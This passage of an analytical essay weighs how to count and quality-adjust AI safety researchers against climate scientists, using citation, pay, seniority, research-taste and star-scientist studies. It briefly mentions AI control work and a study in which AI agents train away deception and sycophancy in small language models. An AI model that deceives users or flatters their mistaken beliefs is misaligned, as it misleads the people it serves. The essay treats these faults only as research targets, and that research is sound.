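where p is again the price of a unit of ability and w̄ is average ability. We want the second factor but observe only the product. AI companies compete for people with machine-learning skills because those people can help to build profitable products, and this raises the pay of safety staff who have the same skills. Many climate scientists work at universities or public agencies with fixed pay scales. If a safety researcher at a company earns four times as much as a climate scientist, the whole difference could come from the price. Pay is unreliable even within AI safety, since someone who moves from a company to a nonprofit may take a large pay cut without becoming any less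 able.

Experts can allow for things that databases miss, such as a negative result that saved everyone time, and their judgement can differ sharply from citation counts. When Carbon Brief asked scientists in 2015 to name the most influential climate papers, they most often chose a 1967 paper by Manabe and Richard Wetherald (McSweeney 2015, *The most ‘cited’ climate change papers*). That paper isn't among the 190 most cited works in Carbon Brief's database, perhaps because its results became so familiar that people stopped citing the original.

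Experts are more likely to think of famous colleagues, so cumulative advantage affects their judgements too. Very few people know both fields well enough to say how much alignment research matches the value of a good regional climate projection. Within AI safety, experts also disagree about which kinds of work address the problem at all.

### Time on the problem, and how much outside work counts

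Weighting researchers by the share of their time they spend on a problem has one clear advantage, since an hour is the same unit in every field. Headcounts in FTEs already weight this way. But time doesn't measure quality, and someone has to decide which work is relevant. McAleese's count, for example, mostly leaves out academics who don't call their work AI safety.

In 2020, Gavin Leech tried to estimate the contribution of such academics. He argued that AI safety was less neglected than it looked, because ordinary computer scientists do some of the work without intending to. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dust may throw away dusty valuables or tear open a cushion to reach the dust inside, so its engineers have to solve a small alignment problem before their company can sell it. Another example is research on making AI systems easier to inspect, which Leech noted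 was central to six of eleven then-current proposals for aligning advanced AI.

Leech started with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and estimated what share of their work was relevant:

relevant share = C · CS · SL + S · SL

Here C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, and CS is the part of that research that also helps with short-term safety. S is the share that is directly about short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI. Leech assumed that adjacent academic work was 80% less effective than work aimed at that long-term problem, and so counted each relevant academic as a fifth of a dedicated researcher.

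All of these inputs were rough guesses. As an illustration with values that are not Leech's own, suppose there are 90,000 academics, C is 90%, CS and S are 5% each, and SL is 10%. The relevant share is then 0.95%, or 855 people, who do as much as 171 dedicated researchers after the 80% discount. An annual review of the field covered about 110 researchers who published in 2019, most of them in or close to the dedicated community. This agrees with Leech's conclusion that the academic contribution was at least of the same order as that of the dedicated community. Leech was confident that the contribution was notable but had little confidence in the exact estimate. The estimate left out industry, non-technical work and the university centres best known for AI safety, which Leech counted as part of the dedicated community.

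The result depends heavily on the discount. One reader thought that not having the long-term problem in mind might make research only 10% less useful, but wouldn't have been very surprised if the figure were 98%. With the illustrative values, the academics would be equivalent to 770 dedicated researchers at a 10% discount and 17 at a 98% discount.

The main objection was that Leech's discount was too small. An AI safety researcher replied that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people working toward other goals will rarely help with the core problems. The researcher thought the dedicated community did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. If 110 dedicated researchers did 70%, the 855 academics did as much as 47 dedicated researchers, which implies a discount of nearly 95%. The researcher still gave Leech's view a probability of around 30%. Another reader, who worked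 on medical AI, thought that more than 90% of research on explaining AI decisions did very little to show how the systems actually work.

Later evidence partly supports both sides. Leech expected academics to do more safety work over time, and the rise in conference papers that Silva found fits that prediction. But only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's study were mainly about control (limiting the harm that an untrustworthy AI system can do), deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Academic work may be missing some of the most serious problems, or the people who work on them may publish in preprints and company reports, which Silva didn't include.

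Todd replied instead that nearly every problem benefits from work in neighbouring fields. For example, few people work directly on preventing ageing, but much biomedical research helps. Another reader remarked that it would be strange to call animal welfare well staffed just because many academics study animals. Outside help therefore lowers the priority of AI safety only relative to problems that get less such help.

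Todd accepted that the effect is probably larger for fields that look very small. AI safety would then be less neglected relative to climate change than it appears from a direct count, but perhaps not relative to other tiny fields. If outside work added the equivalent of 600 researchers to the 600 in AI safety, and 6,000 to the 60,000 in climate science, the ratio of climate scientists to AI safety researchers would fall from 100 to 55. Adding outside work, discounted for relevance, to AI safety alone would exaggerate the change and give a ratio of 50.

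### Which weights can cross between fields

| Weight | Within one field | Between climate science and AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Paper counts | rough measure of volume | no, a paper represents different amounts of work |
| Journal prestige | limited, misses widely used tools and datasets | no, AI safety has few journals |
| Citations, full credit | poor where team sizes differ | no, favours fields with large teams |
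| Citations, fractional credit and adjusted for field | good for older published work | no, every field has the same average |
| Pay | only among similar employers | no, the price of skills differs |
| Expert judgement | good, if the experts know the work | only with judges who know both fields |
| Share of time on the problem | measures effort, not quality | yes, if the same rule for relevance applies to both |

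The most defensible comparison would count FTEs of relevant work in both fields, with an explicit discount for adjacent research. It would use the same average quality for both fields unless people who know both had good reasons to think otherwise. Citations and expert ratings could still help estimate how unequal researchers are within each field, or choose among candidates for the same job.

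## Seniority and research taste

"Senior" can mean that a researcher has published for a long time, is skilled at carrying out research, or has good research taste, which is skill at choosing problems and approaches that turn out to be worth pursuing. Years of experience are listed on a CV and counted the same way in climate science and AI safety, but giving more weight to researchers with more years would not directly account for research skill or taste. A technician may run experiments flawlessly for twenty years without ever choosing one, while a second-year student may choose problems well but write unreliable code.

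### How papers change over a career

Yu, Marschke and colleagues (2023), in *Publish or Perish*, examined 5.6 million biomedical articles from 1980 to 2009. They measured experience as years since an author's first publication and inferred each author's role from the order of names. In biomedicine, the first author is usually a younger scientist who does the experiments and writes the paper, while the last author usually runs the laboratory. First authors had 7.8 years of experience on average, and last authors had 17.7.

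In a simple comparison by experience, papers get the most citations when the first author has 6–10 years of experience or the last author has 11–15. These papers get only three or four more citations than papers by authors with over 30 years of experience, and the average paper gets 29.5.

Yu and colleagues then gave each author a personal baseline, which in effect compares people with themselves at other ages. The hump disappeared, and citations fell steadily from the start of the career. In this model, papers by the least experienced first authors received 19 more citations than papers by the most experienced, a difference equal to 65% of the average paper's citations. For last authors the difference was 14 citations, or 48% of the average. In 95% of the 289 subfields examined, first authors' citations were highest at the very beginning of their careers. Older authors also cited older work,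 drew on fewer fields and used fewer new concepts.

The two comparisons differ because people with less-cited work tend to stop publishing sooner. Among last authors, the average baseline rises from 8 citations below the norm in the first five years to 3 above it at the end of the career. This can hide a decline. Suppose 100 people enter a field, and 30 produce work worth 3 units a year while the other 70 produce 1 unit each, for an average of 1.6. Twenty years later the 70 have left, and the remaining 30 have declined by a third, to 2 units a year. The veterans are now 25% ahead of the average beginner, although each of them did better work when young.

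The plain comparison is the relevant one for a quality-adjusted headcount, because the weights should reflect what today's senior and junior researchers produce, whatever the reason. The differences in that comparison are at most 13% of the average paper's citations, so weighting papers by their authors' experience would hardly change the headcount. The personal decline matters more to a funder considering moving money from older to younger scientists. Yu and colleagues warn that such a shift would support people at their most creative, but also many who are less able than the veterans.

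By contrast, the number of papers a researcher publishes per year peaks after 21–25 years, at about 1.7 papers more than at the start. Citations to a researcher's most-cited paper of each year change little over a career, presumably because publishing more papers makes up for a lower average. This is close to the random-impact rule that Sinatra and colleagues found among physicists, whose best paper could come at any point.

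The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. Scientists gain a year of experience with each calendar year, so no method can completely separate ageing from changes in science. Yu and colleagues first removed the average differences between years and subfields, which may also have removed some of the effect of ageing. They also considered whether senior scientists' papers get worse because they write more papers and work with weaker students. The decline remained after they adjusted for the first author's baseline and the number of papers. They hesitate to extend the result beyond biomedicine, and it doesn't measure how well senior scientists choose problems for other people.

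### What researchers mean by taste

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic known for work on how neural networks function internally, divides research skill into taste and technique in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours. Taste is the ability to pick good problems and good ways to attack them. Technique, or execution, is the ability to do the work, which includes handling glassware for a chemist and programming and training models for a machine-learning researcher. Some researchers use "taste" more broadly, for every decision in a project without an obvious right answer, such as whether to investigate a strange result.

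Olah thinks people learn technique by working side by side, for example by programming together, but that taste is harder to learn because feedback is slow. In the rough note *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Olah points out that testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. At three a year, a researcher would need a decade to see how thirty of their choices turned out.

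The note suggests easier substitutes. A researcher can ask a mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10 and then discuss the ratings they disagree with. The researcher can also watch what happens when other people publish ideas the researcher had thought of too.

A drawback of learning from mentors is that it passes on a community's habits along with its good judgement. In one of the dissenting replies Olah includes, the machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy wrote that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that colleagues had first dismissed most of his best work as useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since we rarely hear from people who ignored their mentors and failed.

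The essay *Two rules for good research taste* describes taste as tacit knowledge that people can't pass on effectively without direct experience. On this view, years matter only if researchers spend them choosing problems and finding out how their choices turned out. A researcher who has spent ten years carrying out a supervisor's ideas may have had little of that practice.

### Attempts to measure it

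Most recent attempts to measure research taste come from people testing whether AI systems have it. They have to decide what counts as a good choice, and every available measure is a proxy for how good the choice is.

*TastyBench* measures research taste by testing how well models predict which of two papers will gather citations faster. Leading models did quite badly, but its developers suspect that citation speed is a poor measure of taste. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead tests whether proposals resemble what scientists went on to do. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, and the researchers compared these proposals with papers from 2026. The models identified the tasks and methods that each community was working on but rarely proposed its specific approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI ones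 closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success.

Both measures would penalise someone who was right when the rest of the field was wrong. The expert ratings in *IdeaTaste* provide a partial check on this. Experts gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that most of those ideas were weak rather than opportunities everyone else had missed.

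If taste and execution are separate skills, some models should be much better at one than the other. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) compares eleven models on a taste test and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked fifth at fixing bugs and tenth on taste, while GPT-5.5 ranked eighth at fixing bugs and second on taste. With so few models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.04 to 0.89, so the two skills could be almost unrelated or strongly correlated.

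### How far AI safety researchers agree

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested research taste in AI safety. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions about safety. They recruited ten researchers from MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety research, and Constellation, an independent research centre. Four of the ten were assigned to each question and scored its proposals from 1 to 5. After scoring alone, the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and stated how confident they were.

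For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident in both scores and had set them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. These rules left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as that researcher 60% of the time. Scores from the two researchers who hadn't taken part in that researcher's discussion matched the choice 77% of the time.

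To see what 77% means, suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently identifies it with probability q. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If agreement is 77%, q is about 0.87. Even a perfect judge would then match only 87% of the labels, because the other 13% would be wrong. On the same assumptions, a model that matches 60% of the labels identifies the better proposal about 64% of the time.

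The researchers agreed far less before Baig and colleagues selected the clearest pairs:

| Judgements compared | Agreement | Implied q |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% |
| All, after discussion | 49% | no better than chance |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% | 80% |
| The 92 selected pairs | 77% | 87% |

Discussion made separate pairs of researchers agree more only where they were strongly confident, which was true of 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. For an ordinary pair of proposals, one researcher's preference barely predicted another's.

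Baig and colleagues analysed transcripts of the discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to one person misreading the proposal and 6% to confusing text. More serious causes were different expectations about how well a technique would work (23%) and different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility (21%). In another 9%, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time would fix the misreadings, but not disagreements about how future AI systems will behave.

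Agreement can also make the researchers seem more accurate than they are. If all ten had learned the same mistaken assumption, they would agree and still be wrong. The formula treats their errors as independent, but people who work in the same small field probably share some of them.

The comparison with AI models has further weaknesses. Readers of the online summary of *TASTE* objected that the humans had discussed the proposals and the models had not. One reader calculated that the humans spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The study team replied that it might be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

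The sample is also small. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was only just above chance. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions, but only about a quarter right on the other 18, apparently because it gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question. That fault may be easy to correct.

These results limit how much taste can contribute to a quality-adjusted headcount. If experienced colleagues can't agree on which of two ordinary proposals is better, a funder who asks one of them to identify researchers with good taste will get a very noisy answer. This is true even if some researchers have far better taste than others and taste matters enormously.

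### AI agents against experienced researchers

Judging an idea beforehand matters less when a test can score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents that look for ways to correct faults in small language models. They chose ten faults that standard tests can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes applying it on a single chip, saw the score and tried again.

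For comparison, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. They had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing a result.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, no human idea improved the safety scores without damaging the model's general ability. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips used for training. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

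Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the agents could learn from their results and the humans couldn't. The agents also had many more attempts, about 150 scored methods for each fault compared with about four human ideas. If idea quality follows a bell curve, the best of 150 averages about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four about 1.0. The agents could therefore have won even if their typical idea was no better than a typical human one.

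In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that the agents didn't need a person to tell them where to start, but they still drew on human ideas. Both groups had read a survey of the published literature, and 98% of the methods for sycophancy followed one approach that builds on a 2023 paper. In a single trial run without the survey, the agents corrected 21% of the fault, compared with 29% with it.

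People also made choices before the search began, such as which faults to study and which tests to trust. The human group may not have included the strongest researchers, who might have had better ideas with more time and resources.

### Does cheap execution make judgement scarcer?

If AI agents can run experiments for a few dollars, human researchers' main job may be deciding what to try. One view is that their judgement then becomes the scarce resource, which makes researchers with good taste more valuable.

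This view has a fair amount of support. Chen and colleagues' agents had a score to improve, but nobody has a test for a fault that hasn't appeared yet, so someone has to guess what to look for. Some faults may show up only when an AI system works on its own for days, and then 150 attempts would be impractical. Current models also seem better at solving problems than at choosing them. *Reinforcement learning agency and taste* argues that models have improved regularly at mathematics and coding while lagging at long-term research taste. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly complains that a recent OpenAI model can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted.

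The opposing view is that when ideas are easy to test, testing replaces judgement. Suppose a team has ten ideas whose values follow a bell curve. If it can try only one, picking at random gives it an average idea, while a perfect judge would pick one that is typically 1.54 standard deviations better. If it can try all ten, it finds the best one without any judge. A more realistic judge, who picks the better of two ideas 62% of the time (the rate implied by the 53% agreement in *TASTE*), would gain only about 0.6 standard deviations when choosing from ten.

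Quick experiments could also make taste easier to acquire. According to Olah, taste develops slowly because each test of an idea takes months. If a test takes half an hour, a newcomer can see the results of more ideas in a month than an older colleague saw in ten years.

The second argument works only if the team can recognise the best result. With a reliable score, trying everything is better than choosing well, and the human ideas in Chen and colleagues' experiment added nothing measurable. A team that tries all ten ideas without such a score still needs someone to judge the results. Much of AI safety lacks a reliable score because it concerns systems that don't exist yet. As ideas become easier to try, experienced judgement therefore probably becomes less valuable for well-defined faults and more valuable elsewhere, and a researcher's weight will depend increasingly on which kind of problem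 they work on.

### Supervision as a limit on growth

A researcher with good taste can apply it to other people's work as well as their own. Anthropic's fellowship programme, for example, uses project proposals written by full-time researchers at Anthropic, the nonprofit Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Baig and colleagues collected 93 of these proposals from two cohorts. Each proposal describes a four-month project for one or two people.

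When research works this way, a field needs both people who set directions and people who carry out the work, and the value of one more person depends on which kind is in short supply. Let S be the number of seniors and J the number of juniors, and suppose that each senior can guide at most five juniors. A senior produces 1 unit of research of their own. A junior with guidance also produces 1 unit, but a junior without guidance produces only 0.2, because they often choose poor problems or get stuck. Then

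output = S + min(J, 5S) + 0.2 · max(J − 5S, 0)

The assumed field of 600 AI safety researchers can have very different outputs depending on the mix:

| Seniors and juniors | Places with guidance | Output | One more junior adds | One more senior adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 480 | 600 | 600 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 and 500 | 500 | 600 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 80 and 520 | 400 | 504 | 0.2 | 5 |

With 120 seniors, there are 120 free places for juniors to be supervised, so a new junior gets guidance and produces a full unit of research. A new senior adds only their own research, since no junior is waiting for a supervisor. With 80 seniors, 120 juniors have no guidance, and a new junior adds only 0.2 units. A new senior adds 5 units, 1 from their own research and 4 from guiding five juniors, each of whom goes from producing 0.2 units to 1.

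On that side of the limit, persuading one senior to stay in the field does as much good as hiring 25 juniors. In a field with exactly 100 seniors and 500 juniors, neither kind of recruit adds much alone, because a new senior would have no juniors to guide and no senior would be free to guide a new junior. But one senior and five juniors who arrive together add 6 units.

A sharp limit of five is artificial, since most supervisors can take on a sixth student and give everyone a little less time. Yu and colleagues use a smoother version in their own model of scientific careers. Each junior writes one paper, and a senior's contribution to it shrinks as they divide their effort among more juniors. If that contribution is proportional to the square root of the senior's time per paper, and the abilities are those of the veterans and beginners in the earlier example, then

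output = 2 · √(S · J) + 1.6 · J

With two juniors per senior, one more senior adds about 0.6 times as much as one more junior. With five juniors per senior, the two add about the same, and with ten, the senior adds 1.65 times as much. A shortage of seniors still makes each one more valuable, but gradually, and a new junior always adds something.

AI agents could change these numbers in either direction. If they need the same guidance as human juniors, they will take up supervision places, and a field short of seniors will gain little from them. If they work well without guidance, as Chen and colleagues' agents did on measurable faults, the number of seniors will no longer limit that kind of work.

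### How many seniors a growing field has

A field that grows quickly has a high proportion of newcomers. If it grows at a steady rate g and a fraction s of the people who were in it T years ago are still there, the share of current members with at least T years in the field is

share = s / (1 + g)^T

McAleese estimated that technical AI safety grew by 21% a year. At that rate, if nobody left, 39% of its researchers would have at least five years in the field and 15% would have at least ten. Climate publications grew by more than 10% a year over three decades. If the number of climate researchers grew by 10% a year and nobody left, the shares would be 62% and 39%.

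If each senior can supervise at most five juniors, at least one researcher in six must be able to supervise. A field that grows by 21% a year can manage this if people learn to supervise within 9.4 years, or within 5.8 years if half of the earlier members have left. At 10% growth, the limits are 18.8 and 11.5 years. Climate science therefore has about twice as long as AI safety to train its supervisors. Both fields can also recruit people who learned to supervise elsewhere, which the formula does not include.

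AI safety trains people quickly by its own standards. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of AI models, told 80,000 Hours that in a small and fast-growing field "you can become one of the most experienced people extremely fast". Nanda put much of this down to luck and good timing. Baig and colleagues recruited researchers for their experience, which ranged from six months to four years. Chen and colleagues' experienced researchers averaged 2.5 years, while the average first author of a biomedical paper, usually the junior partner, had been publishing for 7.8 years.

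If 2.5 years of experience is enough to guide others, AI safety has plenty of potential supervisors and can absorb many more juniors. But someone who tests a few of their own ideas a year will have finished fewer than ten tests in that time. We would expect the low agreement in *TASTE* if many of the field's senior people were still learning which problems are worth working on, but a hard subject would produce the same disagreement among veterans.

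## How leading researchers affect the rest of a field

A senior who guides five juniors adds more to a field than their own work, but a quality-adjusted headcount credits them only with what they produce themselves. Adding up individual weights assumes that researchers don't change one another's output. If they do, then

value of adding researcher i = wᵢ + Σ sᵢⱼ

where wᵢ is the newcomer's own weight and sᵢⱼ is the amount by which they raise or lower the output of another researcher, j. Economists call these effects on others spillovers. A spillover is positive if, for example, a leader passes on good ideas, and negative if a newcomer takes a job that someone else would have had.

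Strong researchers tend to choose strong colleagues, so simply comparing people who work with leading researchers to people who don't would give a misleading answer. Economists have instead used natural experiments, events that add or remove researchers for reasons unrelated to their colleagues' work.

### What collaborators lose when a star dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. These "superstars" belonged to an elite of about 10,000 scientists, roughly 5% of the profession, chosen for their citations, grants, patents, prizes or membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The 112 had 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of US medical schools, an average of 47 each. Azoulay and colleagues matched almost every coauthor with a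 similar coauthor of a living star, and compared the two groups' publications before and after the superstar's death, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

The bereaved coauthors' output fell by 8.2%. Some of the lost output was work they would have done with the star, but their output without the star also fell, by 5.3%. The decline became clear after three or four years and showed no sign of ending, so grief probably doesn't explain it. When Azoulay and colleagues assigned invented dates of death to the matched coauthors, they found no effect.

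The evidence that well-connected stars helped coauthors to get grants was weak. Coauthors lost no more if the star had sat on a government funding panel, and former trainees lost no more than other coauthors. Working at the same institution made no clear difference either. Coauthors whose research interests were closer to the star's did lose more. The reported coefficients imply a fall of about 17% for the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and about 6% for the rest. Si and Wang (2026) also used the deaths of eminent life scientists, and found that high-quality output fell significantly only among partners whose work was intellectually close to the star's. Both results suggest that coauthors mainly lost a source of ideas.

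If 47 coauthors each lose 5.3% of their output when a star dies, together they lose roughly what 2.5 average coauthors produce. The stars had written about 140 papers each by the time they died, while the average coauthor had written 88 and was about eight years behind in their career. By this crude measure, a star's own output equaled that of about 1.6 coauthors, so a headcount that weighted stars by their own output alone would miss more than half of what they contributed.

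Ordinary researchers probably have a much smaller effect on their coauthors' output than stars do. Coauthors of the most-cited quarter of stars lost about 11% of their output, while coauthors of the other stars lost about 3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference was only marginally significant, but even the less-cited stars were far above the average scientist.

Azoulay and colleagues measured the effect of losing a leader, and gaining one may not have an equal and opposite effect. They couldn't rule out that stars helped their coauthors in other ways, such as by influencing journal editors. Their data cover only coauthors with faculty posts, so they leave out most of what a star does for students and can't show whether people who weren't coauthors benefit from a star's absence.

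### Who moves into a star's research area

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied how the deaths of leading researchers affect others in their field. The title comes from the physicist Max Planck's remark that new truths win because their opponents eventually die. The sample was 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. Some died suddenly and others after a long illness.

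This time Azoulay and colleagues studied research topics. For each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of their life, they used a text-matching tool to find other papers on the same subject, based on keywords, titles and abstracts but not citations. This produced 3,076 narrow subfields, which they compared with 31,142 similar subfields of stars who were still alive. They left out the stars' own papers.

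After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers before the death, so the change in the total was roughly

0.11 · (−20.7%) + 0.89 · 8.6% ≈ +5.4%

This is close to the direct estimate of 5.2%, which was too imprecise to rule out no change. Most of the additional papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They addressed its central questions but cited newer work and drew more on sources from outside it. The increase was largest among the most highly cited papers, while the number of little-cited papers by non-collaborators fell slightly, if at all.

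The two studies' findings are compatible because one followed people and the other followed topics. When a star dies, collaborators become less productive, and outsiders make up for the lost work in the star's area. Azoulay and colleagues found that the outsiders' total output didn't rise, so their new papers replaced work they would have done in other areas. A field can therefore gain when outsiders enter it, even if science as a whole produces no more.

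It is less clear what had kept the outsiders away. Very few stars could have blocked them directly, since only three of the 452 had sat on a government funding panel in their last five years and only three had edited a journal. Nearly all the new entry happened in the subfields of the most accomplished stars. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders preferred not to compete with such a prominent figure.

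Even after one of these stars died, some subfields seemed easier to enter than others:

- Fewer outsiders entered where researchers shared a narrow set of ideas and mostly cited one another.
- Fewer entered where the researchers formed a close group who often wrote papers together.
- Fewer entered where the star's collaborators sat on funding panels, wrote many journal editorials or held a large share of the subfield's grants.

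These patterns are tentative. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and they are only correlations, because nobody randomly assigned subfields to be open or closed.

In the 2015 working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars tend to keep their leading position "a bit too long", but add that they don't consider stars a net negative for science. The increase was largest in subfields where the star's work had been losing momentum, which supports the idea that stars stay too long. However, stars who died relatively young accounted for most of the effect, whereas we might expect the oldest leaders to be the ones who had stayed too long.

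A leading researcher's spillovers include work that other people decide not to do. Adding a leader to a field helps people who share the leader's ideas but may put off people who would have brought different ones. Ordinary researchers have little effect of either kind, so a headcount that simply adds up each researcher's weight probably describes them better than it describes leaders.

### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

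In 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Some departments lost many of their best people and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to the work of those who stayed. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, examined records of physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Losing colleagues in their own department did not make the remaining scientists less productive, even if the colleagues had been very good.

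According to the abstract of an earlier version of *Peer Effects in Science*, however, professors' productivity depended strongly on having high-quality coauthors, wherever they worked. The quality of the local faculty was also very important for doctoral students, who had few contacts outside their own university. Together with the American results, this suggests that leaders influence others by working with them and training them, and that merely being in the same department has very little effect.

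Departments as a whole still lost output. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) found that a 10% loss of scientific staff reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and that the reduction persisted in the long run. A 10% loss of buildings and equipment to wartime bombing reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and departments later recovered. Losing star scientists caused much larger reductions. These results are compatible with those for individual colleagues, because a department that loses a productive scientist loses that person's work even if everyone else continues as before. Adding up individual researchers' weights would therefore have given about the right total for a department.

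The dismissals took place during wider political upheaval, which may have affected the scientists who stayed in ways that are hard to separate from the effects of losing colleagues. According to a summary on an LSE blog, science now relies much more on expensive equipment, so it isn't clear how far the comparison between people and buildings still applies.

### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

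The collapse of the Soviet Union tested what happens when a field gains strong researchers. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked largely apart for decades and specialised in different areas. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American paper on integral equations, but only 0.06 for every American paper in statistics. More than 1,000 of them later emigrated, including 336 who settled in the United States. Between 1992 and 2008 they published an average of 27 papers each, compared with 7 for the Americans already there.

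Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, measured how closely the earlier work of 29,392 American mathematicians matched Soviet specialities. They then compared how those with the greatest overlap and those with little overlap fared after 1992.

After Soviet émigrés arrived, the American mathematicians whose work overlapped most with Soviet specialities did worse on average, although there were good reasons to expect them to do better. Persi Diaconis, for example, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help, then found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Compared with someone whose work had no correlation with Soviet specialities, someone with a perfect correlation published 0.13 fewer papers a year. The quarter with the most overlap produced about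 15% fewer papers that ranked among the most-cited 5%. Those who wrote papers with an émigré avoided this decline, but they didn't produce more such papers than before.

Borjas and Doran describe the loss as about a third of the average American's output, but that figure compares no overlap with perfect overlap. Among Americans who supervised doctoral students, the average correlation measuring overlap was 0.09, which implies a loss of about 3%. Most lost little output, though a minority had large losses.

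The émigrés seem to have harmed incumbent mathematicians mainly because the number of jobs hardly changed. Full-time faculty in departments that granted doctorates rose only from 6,008 to 6,147 between 1990–91 and 1994–95, and fell slightly at the leading departments. Younger mathematicians were the most affected. If their university later hired an émigré, they were about ten percentage points more likely to move, usually to a university with far less research. Others stopped publishing. Incumbents were harmed more in countries that received more émigrés, and in countries whose mathematicians published in internationally competitive journals. Borjas and Doran therefore think that competition for journal space and attention mattered as well as competition for jobs.

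They also estimated how many papers American mathematicians would have published without the émigrés:

| Papers a year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from Americans without the émigrés | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Published by Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Published by émigrés | 371 | 433 |
| Actual total | 9,246 | 7,831 |

The actual total did not differ significantly from the expected one in either period. By the estimates for 1992–1999, American output fell by more papers than émigrés added. By the estimates for the full period, it fell by about one paper for every three that émigrés added, but the uncertainty is so large that the true number could be none or all three. The results for citations are similar, with perhaps a small gain in quality. Nobody knows what the unwritten papers of displaced mathematicians would have led to.

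If a field has a fixed number of jobs, a new researcher contributes the difference between their weight and that of the person they displace. A leader can still improve the field, because the person displaced is likely to be weaker, but an ordinary recruit who displaces another ordinary researcher adds almost nothing. Giving the newcomer full credit is reasonable only if the field can create a new position.

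In *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger found a more encouraging effect from another group of émigrés, chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in these chemists' fields, compared with the fields of other German chemists. The increase came from new people whom the émigrés attracted to their fields. As in the mathematics study, researchers who were already there did not become more productive. The effects may have differed because the number of inventors who can work on a kind of chemistry is probably more flexible than the number of university posts in mathematics.

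### Does progress rest on a few leaders or on many contributors?

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in 1930 that experimental science advances largely through the work of mediocre people, each of whom adds a small piece. If he was right, a raw headcount is a reasonable measure of a field, but if a few leaders do nearly all of the important work, counting the other researchers is of little use.

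In 1972, the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested this claim, which they called the Ortega hypothesis. They found that even little-known physicists mostly cited eminent ones. They concluded that only a few scientists contribute to progress, and suggested that having fewer scientists might not slow science down. Azoulay and colleagues cite this result as one reason for studying star scientists.

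Critics objected that citations are a poor record of influence. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts found that the papers they examined cited only about 30% of the earlier work those papers visibly relied on, and argued that citation counts therefore couldn't settle the question. Copying references from other papers, a practice Simkin described, would also favour famous names, even if nobody had used their work. In climate science, citations largely leave out the weather observers whose measurements went into the major datasets.

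Later evidence from citations has mostly supported the Coles. In 2010 Lutz Bornmann, Félix de Moya Anegón and Loet Leydesdorff looked at papers from 2003 in the life, health, physical and social sciences. In all four areas, highly cited papers cited earlier highly cited work more often than less cited papers did. This suggests that the best research builds mainly on other leading research, although the objection that citations miss much of what researchers use still applies.

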